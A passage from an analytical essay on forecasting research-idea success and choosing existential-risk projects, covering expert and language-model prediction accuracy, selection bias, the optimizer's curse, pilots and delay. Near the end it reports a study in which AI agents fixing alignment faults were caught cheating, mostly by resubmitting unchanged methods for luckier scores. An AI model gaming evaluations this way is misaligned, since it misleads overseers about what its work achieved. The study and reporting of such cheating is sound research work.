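The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On average, an individual's answer matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would match their own majority 68.8% of the time. Wen and colleagues considered the experts' agreement similar to that between reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

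The study also selected the best expert in each topic, and together these five were right 60% of the time. However, it used the same pairs to choose the best experts and to measure their accuracy. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs each, the highest score among them would average about 69%. The 60% figure is therefore no evidence that some experts were reliably better. A team that wants to find its best forecaster has to choose that person on one set of projects and test them on another.

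Wen and colleagues also tried language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, it was right 77% of the time on 1,585 newer pairs. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, a system that combined the trained model with a search of earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time, getting seven more pairs right than the experts' majority. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, whose results it could not have seen.

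The scores of models and people are not directly comparable. The study asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while a person who guessed once would score 50%. The trained model's 77% is therefore more impressive than it looks.

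Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later ran a larger study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods. They trained a small model that reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. A version that also explained its reasoning reached 71.4%. Stronger general models have appeared since, so a model without special training could probably now score above 61.1%.

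In the main test, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method worked best at the time. Predicting results in a later year is harder. Mule and colleagues therefore also tested their models on 705 pairs from papers dated 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis, and reported that the models kept some of their predictive ability.

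These results do not mean that a team can give its longlist to a language model. The models were trained on thousands of past comparisons with known winners. A team comparing projects to reduce existential risk has no similar data, since even Sempere's review covered only 23 grants and relied on one person's opinion of each. A model without such training would have to rely on what people have written about similar projects, and might repeat those people's mistakes.

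*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models' reliability as judges varies greatly between tasks, and that their ratings need to be checked against human ones. It also cites evidence that models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews. This check is sensible if the aim is to save people's time, but it only tests whether the model agrees with people, and Wen's experts did no better than chance.

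### How far the results apply to existential risk

People who choose projects to reduce existential risk probably judge them less well than researchers judge AI methods, because they get far less feedback. Researchers who work on language models see experiments succeed and fail every few weeks, so they have many chances to correct their intuitions. If frequent feedback did not make Wen's experts reliable, insiders who get hardly any have little reason to trust their own fine distinctions between projects.

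However, experts in both studies had a harder task than the first round of screening. The pairs in Wen's study came from published papers, so most of the ideas were at least competent, while a longlist also contains plainly weak proposals. The evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a ranking of the top ten ideas than a decision to drop the bottom hundred.

Two published methods often differ by a small margin, whereas one project to reduce existential risk may be worth ten or a hundred times as much as another. Large differences are easier to detect than small ones if they are visible in the proposal, for example because one project would reach 20 students and another 2,000, but not if they depend on something nobody knows yet, such as whether a government will ask for the project's advice.

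None of these studies applied quick scores, explicit estimates and insiders' opinions to the same projects and then compared each method with later results. In Wen's study, for instance, only specialists judged the pairs, not generalists. The studies can lower a team's confidence in early judgement, but they don't show which of the three methods to use.

### The ideas nobody followed up

A team learns something about the projects it chooses but almost nothing about those it rejects. Suppose it considers 100 ideas and carries out 20, of which 10 succeed. The table shows two possibilities for the other 80.

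| | Selection works well | Selection is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 20 chosen | 10 | 10 |
| Would-be successes among the 80 rejected | 8 | 40 |
| Share of good ideas the team found | 56% | 20% |

The team sees the same record in both cases. In the second case, it would have done equally well by choosing at random, but it can't tell, because the 40 projects it wrongly rejected are never carried out. Its 50% success rate may even make it more confident in its method.

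Looking only at chosen projects can also make a good method seem useless. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with results across all 100 ideas, and the team carries out the 20 highest-scoring ones. Those 20 all scored well, so their scores differ much less than those of the full list. If scores and results follow bell curves, the expected correlation among the chosen projects is only about 0.26. With 20 projects, the team could easily find no correlation and wrongly conclude that scoring was useless.

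Rejected ideas are hard to follow up. Many never start because nobody funds them, which doesn't show that the rejection was right. Others find a different funder, but that funder presumably saw promise in them, so they are probably better than the average rejected idea. A team that counted only these would overestimate how many good projects it had missed.

The clearest test would be to carry out some rejected ideas chosen at random, as Si and colleagues in effect did when they assigned ideas without regard to their scores. The sample would have to be quite large to rule out many false rejections. If a team tried 20 of its 80 rejected ideas and all of them failed, as many as 11 of the 80 (14%) could still be good. Few funders would pay for 20 projects that they expected to fail, and some projects, such as those that might spread dangerous information, should not be tried even as a test.

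A funder could instead randomise only among applications close to its funding bar, where it hardly knows which to prefer. This sacrifices little expected value. Two years later, the funder could compare what the funded and unfunded applicants had done. The comparison would show how much difference the money made to borderline projects, but not whether the funder had dismissed an outstanding idea in the first two minutes.

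Studies of this kind may be rare partly because publishing the results would be awkward. Sempere shared his assessments of individual grantees with some of the fund's managers but kept most of them private, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and his judgement might be wrong. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review.

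## How much to research before trying something

Ratings that only loosely track results can still help a team that has many ideas, because the top of a long list lies far above its average. The gain depends on the number of ideas, N, and on the correlation r between ratings and true value. If both follow bell curves, ideas rated z standard deviations above average have true values that average r × z standard deviations above the mean. The top-rated idea therefore beats a random pick, on average, by

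r × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the gain for lists of different lengths.

| Number of ideas | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.86 | 1.73 |

Doubling r, the correlation between a team's ratings and the ideas' true value, doubles the gain, but lengthening the list from ten ideas to 300 less than doubles it. A team that rates ten ideas with a correlation of 0.6 therefore gains slightly more (0.92) than one that rates 300 with a correlation of 0.3 (0.86). Rethink Priorities spent 30 hours scoring about 300 ideas in 2023, and could have spent three hours on each of ten ideas instead. Nobody has measured how much three hours of study improves a rating in this field. If it raises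 the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, the short list is at least as good.

A team with time for both does much better. The ten highest-rated of 300 ideas average about 0.66 standard deviations above the mean when r is 0.3. Choosing among those ten with the better method adds about 0.86, for a total of about 1.5. This is the best argument for a funnel, but it assumes that the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If the same people carry a mistaken belief from the first round into the second, the second round adds less.

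Asking an insider for ideas is a shortcut. Suppose the insider suggests ten that are already half a standard deviation better than the average idea on a longlist. Studying those ten brings the total gain to about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly as much as the funnel gives, without the need to score 300 ideas first.

### Why the winner disappoints

The idea with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because of luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even when no single estimate is biased. Their simplest example, which the EA Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options, all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it expects 0.85 on average and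 gets nothing. With 300 worthless options, the highest estimate would average 2.9.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first with less of an overestimate. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are equally spaced. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after a reader found an error in the simulation. The gaps and disappointment below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

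| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure. At that gap, a team chooses the best option almost three times in four but still overestimates its value. A team can therefore rank its options well and still have bad estimates, which matters when it compares the winner with anything outside the list, such as a funding bar.

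The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before making that comparison:

adjusted value = average + r² × (estimate − average)

Suppose the average project on a list is worth 2 units per million dollars, the funding bar is 4, and the top project's estimate is 12. If the correlation r is 0.6, the top project's adjusted value is 2 + 0.6² × (12 − 2) = 5.6, which clears the bar. If r is 0.3, the adjusted value is 2.9, which does not. Although the raw estimate is three times the bar, the project clears it only if r is at least about 0.45.

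This adjustment doesn't change the order of the ideas if every estimate is equally reliable, but in a funnel some estimates are much more reliable than others. An idea that scored 12 after two minutes, with an r of 0.3, has an adjusted score of 2.9. One that scored 7 after a week's study, with an r of 0.7, has an adjusted score of about 4.5 and should rank higher.

The team has to estimate the average and the reliability. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and spread of true values from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the blogger's own paper offered a similar solution a year later. Companies that run many experiments have far more data for these estimates. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a new version of the adjustment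 reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta. A team choosing projects to reduce existential risk has no comparable record and must guess r.

Estimating a project's value in several independent ways, as GiveWell recommends for charities, can at least raise r. One estimate with a correlation of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.09 in the formula. The average of five such estimates gets 0.33 if their errors are independent. People are unlikely to make the adjustment without a rule. The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017) describes research in which Feiler and two colleagues found that the less certain people are about their options, the more they tend to overrate the one they choose.

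### How much projects really differ

A gain of one standard deviation is worth months of research if projects differ enormously, but very little if they are similar. Todd claims in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) that the best interventions are about 10 times as effective as the mean, and perhaps 100 times. He collected cost-effectiveness data on health, education, social policy and climate change. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were around 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean and 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median.

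The mean is the fairer comparison, since it is what someone picking at random would get on average. Todd also thought the measured differences were too large. Each figure combines an intervention's real effect with error, so the top-ranked interventions are disproportionately ones that were overestimated. For example, a 2006 review estimated that mosquito nets provided 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but GiveWell's 2022 estimate implied about 6. Todd attributed most of the drop to errors in the first estimate and some to charities using up the best opportunities.

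The noisier the figures are, the more they need to be cut. One researcher calculated that if estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the top interventions would be about half as good as they looked. Todd repeated the exercise with a correlation of 0.5 and got a 50-fold reduction. In the 2006 review, the top 2.5% averaged about 50 times the median, so a cut of that size would bring them down to about the median. Todd meant the exercise only to show that the effect can be very large. In the end, he guessed that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and that including interventions nobody can measure in advance would widen the spread again.

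Estimation error alone can produce a spread as wide as the one in the health data. If a team estimates a longlist of equally good projects, and each estimate has the 170-fold range of the earlier five-factor calculation, the top 2.5% of its estimates will average about 47 times the median. Health researchers' estimates are surely better than that, so part of the spread they found is real. But a team whose estimates of AI projects differ 50-fold has learned almost nothing about whether the projects themselves do. *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* tested this problem with simulated data and found that estimation error makes extreme values look more common than they are. Such error is a good reason for Todd's condition that a field needs a fair amount of data before prioritising helps.

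Some people think Todd's figure is too low for existential risk. In the discussion of *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, his summary of the article, a commenter argued that funders usually choose between projects that combine several multipliers, such as advocacy for a policy that speeds up a technology, rather than between direct actions such as handing out nets. The commenter said that the products of several multipliers vary far more than any one of them. Todd replied that each added multiplier is another way for the project to fail. He also pointed out that even if 99% of projects achieve nothing and a funder can identify the other 1% with certainty, its choice is only 100 times as good as a random one. He doubted that anyone could choose that well, especially in fields such as advocacy where some projects do harm.

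Brian Tomasik took the opposite view in an essay reposted on the EA Forum. He suspected that charities within one field usually differ in expected value by less than a factor of about 5. Nobody has the data to settle this for AI safety, because doing so would require a reliable measure of what past projects achieved.

The shape of the spread in project value matters as well as its size. The comparison between ten ideas and 300 was based on bell curves, in which extreme values are rare. Suppose instead that projects vary as much as the interventions in the 2006 health review, with a long tail of very good ones, and that ratings track the logarithm of their value. The top-rated project on a poorly judged list of 300 is then worth 4.0 times the average project, compared with 3.6 times for the top-rated project on a well-judged list of ten, so the long list is now slightly better. A team that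 doesn't know how much projects differ can't say which search is better, though either is far better than picking at random.

### What a pilot is worth

Research is useful only if it might change what the team does. Suppose project A is worth 10 units for certain, while project B has a 25% chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. B's average value is 7.5, so without more information the team should choose A. Now suppose that a pilot would show for certain whether B works. A quarter of the time the team would switch to B and get 30, and otherwise it would keep A and get 10:

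0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

The pilot raises the expected value from 10 to 15, so it is worth running if the resources it uses and the value lost to delay total no more than 5 units. If B were worth only 9 when it succeeded, the team would choose A whatever the pilot showed, so the pilot would have no value for this choice.

A team learns less from a real pilot. A pilot of the student policy programme could show within months whether good students apply, but not whether they will influence AI rules in ten years. Suppose B depends on both, each has a 50% chance, and the pilot reveals only the first. If good students apply, B's chance of success rises to 50% and its average value to 15, which beats A. If they don't, the team chooses A, which is worth 10. The expected value before the pilot is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5, so the pilot is worth 2.5 units, half as much as one that revealed everything.

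A pilot is worth even less if almost any project would pass it. Suppose the team judges its pilot by whether participants enjoyed it, and that 80% of good projects and 60% of bad ones pass. A pass then raises B's chance of success from 25% to only about 31%, and its average value to 9.2 units. The team should still choose A, so the pilot has gained it nothing. If only 30% of bad projects passed, a pass would raise B's average value to 14.1 units, and the pilot would be worth 1.75 units. Before running a pilot, a team can write down which result would make it abandon the project and how often a bad project would avoid that result.

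Another week of desk research on a project is worthwhile only if the team can name a finding that would change its choice. Research helps most when two projects look close and the team is very unsure about at least one of them. If one project is clearly better under every plausible assumption, the team should stop researching and start work on it.

### What delay costs

The simplest drawback of research is that it takes time away from project work. Suppose a team has a fixed amount of time to split between the two. Projects produce an average of 10 units a year, with a standard deviation of 5. If the team chooses the most promising of ten ideas, using estimates that correlate with actual output at r = 0.6, its project will produce 14.6 units a year on average. Spending two more months studying another ten ideas equally well would raise that average to 15.6.

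The extra research is worthwhile only if the team has more than about 2.6 years in total. Over five years, the team would gain about 2.3 units, but over one year it would lose 1.6. If the standard deviation between projects were only 2 units, the team would need more than five years to benefit. Charity Entrepreneurship's usual six months of research therefore makes sense for a charity that may run for a decade, but someone planning a six-month research project should spend days or weeks choosing it.

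Political opportunities also close. A researcher at Charity Entrepreneurship defended the estimates for the US antibiotics bill by arguing that policy work does the most good per dollar when "the political door is ajar". The researcher thought raising a policy's chance from 15% to 40% was about as easy as raising it from 1% to 5%. If so, a campaign at the right moment achieves about six times as much as an equally difficult one on an issue that nobody is ready to consider. But legislators may pass or drop a bill while the team is still studying it. If an opportunity has a 10% chance of closing each month, it has only a 53% chance of still being open after six months. The research would have to make the campaign 1.9 times as valuable to make up for the risk of missing the opportunity.

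Rankings can also go out of date, especially when they depend on what AI can do. One idea on Rethink Priorities' 2023 list was a team of software engineers for safety researchers to hire. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that AI agents could do all the engineering for two machine-learning research projects, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Two projects are a small sample, and safety researchers may still need engineers for other work, but the idea's 2023 score is too old to rely on.

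Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators beforehand what agents could do as of June 2026, and even among these people, who follow the field closely, 9 of the 11 who answered wrongly expected agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. If the correlation between ratings and true value falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while a team finishes its research and looks for a founder, the gain from choosing among ten ideas falls from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.62. Teams therefore have to redo part of any ranking of AI projects shortly before launch, and they should leave time for it.

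### When trying costs less than rating

For some technical work, trying an idea now costs a team less than having an expert rate it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score from several standard tests, and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and produced about 150 scored methods.

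Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6.40 per method, not counting the cost of training and testing the models. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, experts spent nine minutes on each pair of ideas, which would cost $22.50 at that rate, and most of them did no better than chance. When trials are this cheap, there is little point in asking people to rank the ideas first.

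Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers, unlike the agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

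A second experiment is more relevant to how carefully to choose a starting point. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents could drop a poor starting idea after a few trials, so the initial choice hardly mattered.

The optimizer's curse applies here too, since the agents' best score is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They guarded against inflated scores with a further test that the agents never saw, and the top method still beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. A fresh test of the winner is better than any formula for adjusting its score, but a team can run one only if trials are cheap and quick enough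 to repeat.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less clearly defined work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to work on each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same weaknesses.

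The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had first considered, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It had in effect run pilots too weak to detect a good idea, then trusted the negative results. AI reviewers repeatedly found the papers' main faults, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money did not limit them.

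This evidence has limits. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Two papers can't show how often agents would fail at such work, and newer models may do better.

The two studies are compatible, because Chen's agents had a score to improve and Kirgis's did not. Without a score, a trial may take little effort, but somebody has to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers partly because each review needed an expert on the exact question and took days. A team that had agents try 150 open-ended ideas would need 150 such reviews, so it would still want to rate the ideas first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that in hard-to-supervise research, both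 people and agents may miss systematic errors and become confident in a wrong answer.

Rating is also worthwhile when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so researchers couldn't run hundreds of quick trials. They suggest building on earlier work by Wen and colleagues to train a model that predicts which experiments will work, then running only the most promising ones.

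Policy and field-building projects can't be scored quickly or tried with little effort. The student programme can't find out in half an hour whether its graduates will improve AI rules. It mainly uses the time of founders, speakers and students, and cheaper AI agents don't save much of that. The team also can't start afresh after each attempt, as Chen's agents did by going back to the same untrained model. Officials remember a bad briefing, and too few ministries would be willing to sit through 150 versions of a workshop.

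Agents may help such projects more with desk research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' literature searches impressed the original authors, though the finished papers made little use of them. If an agent can look for existing programmes in a few minutes, a policy team can check every idea on its longlist instead of only the top 30, and use the hours saved for interviews and a small pilot.
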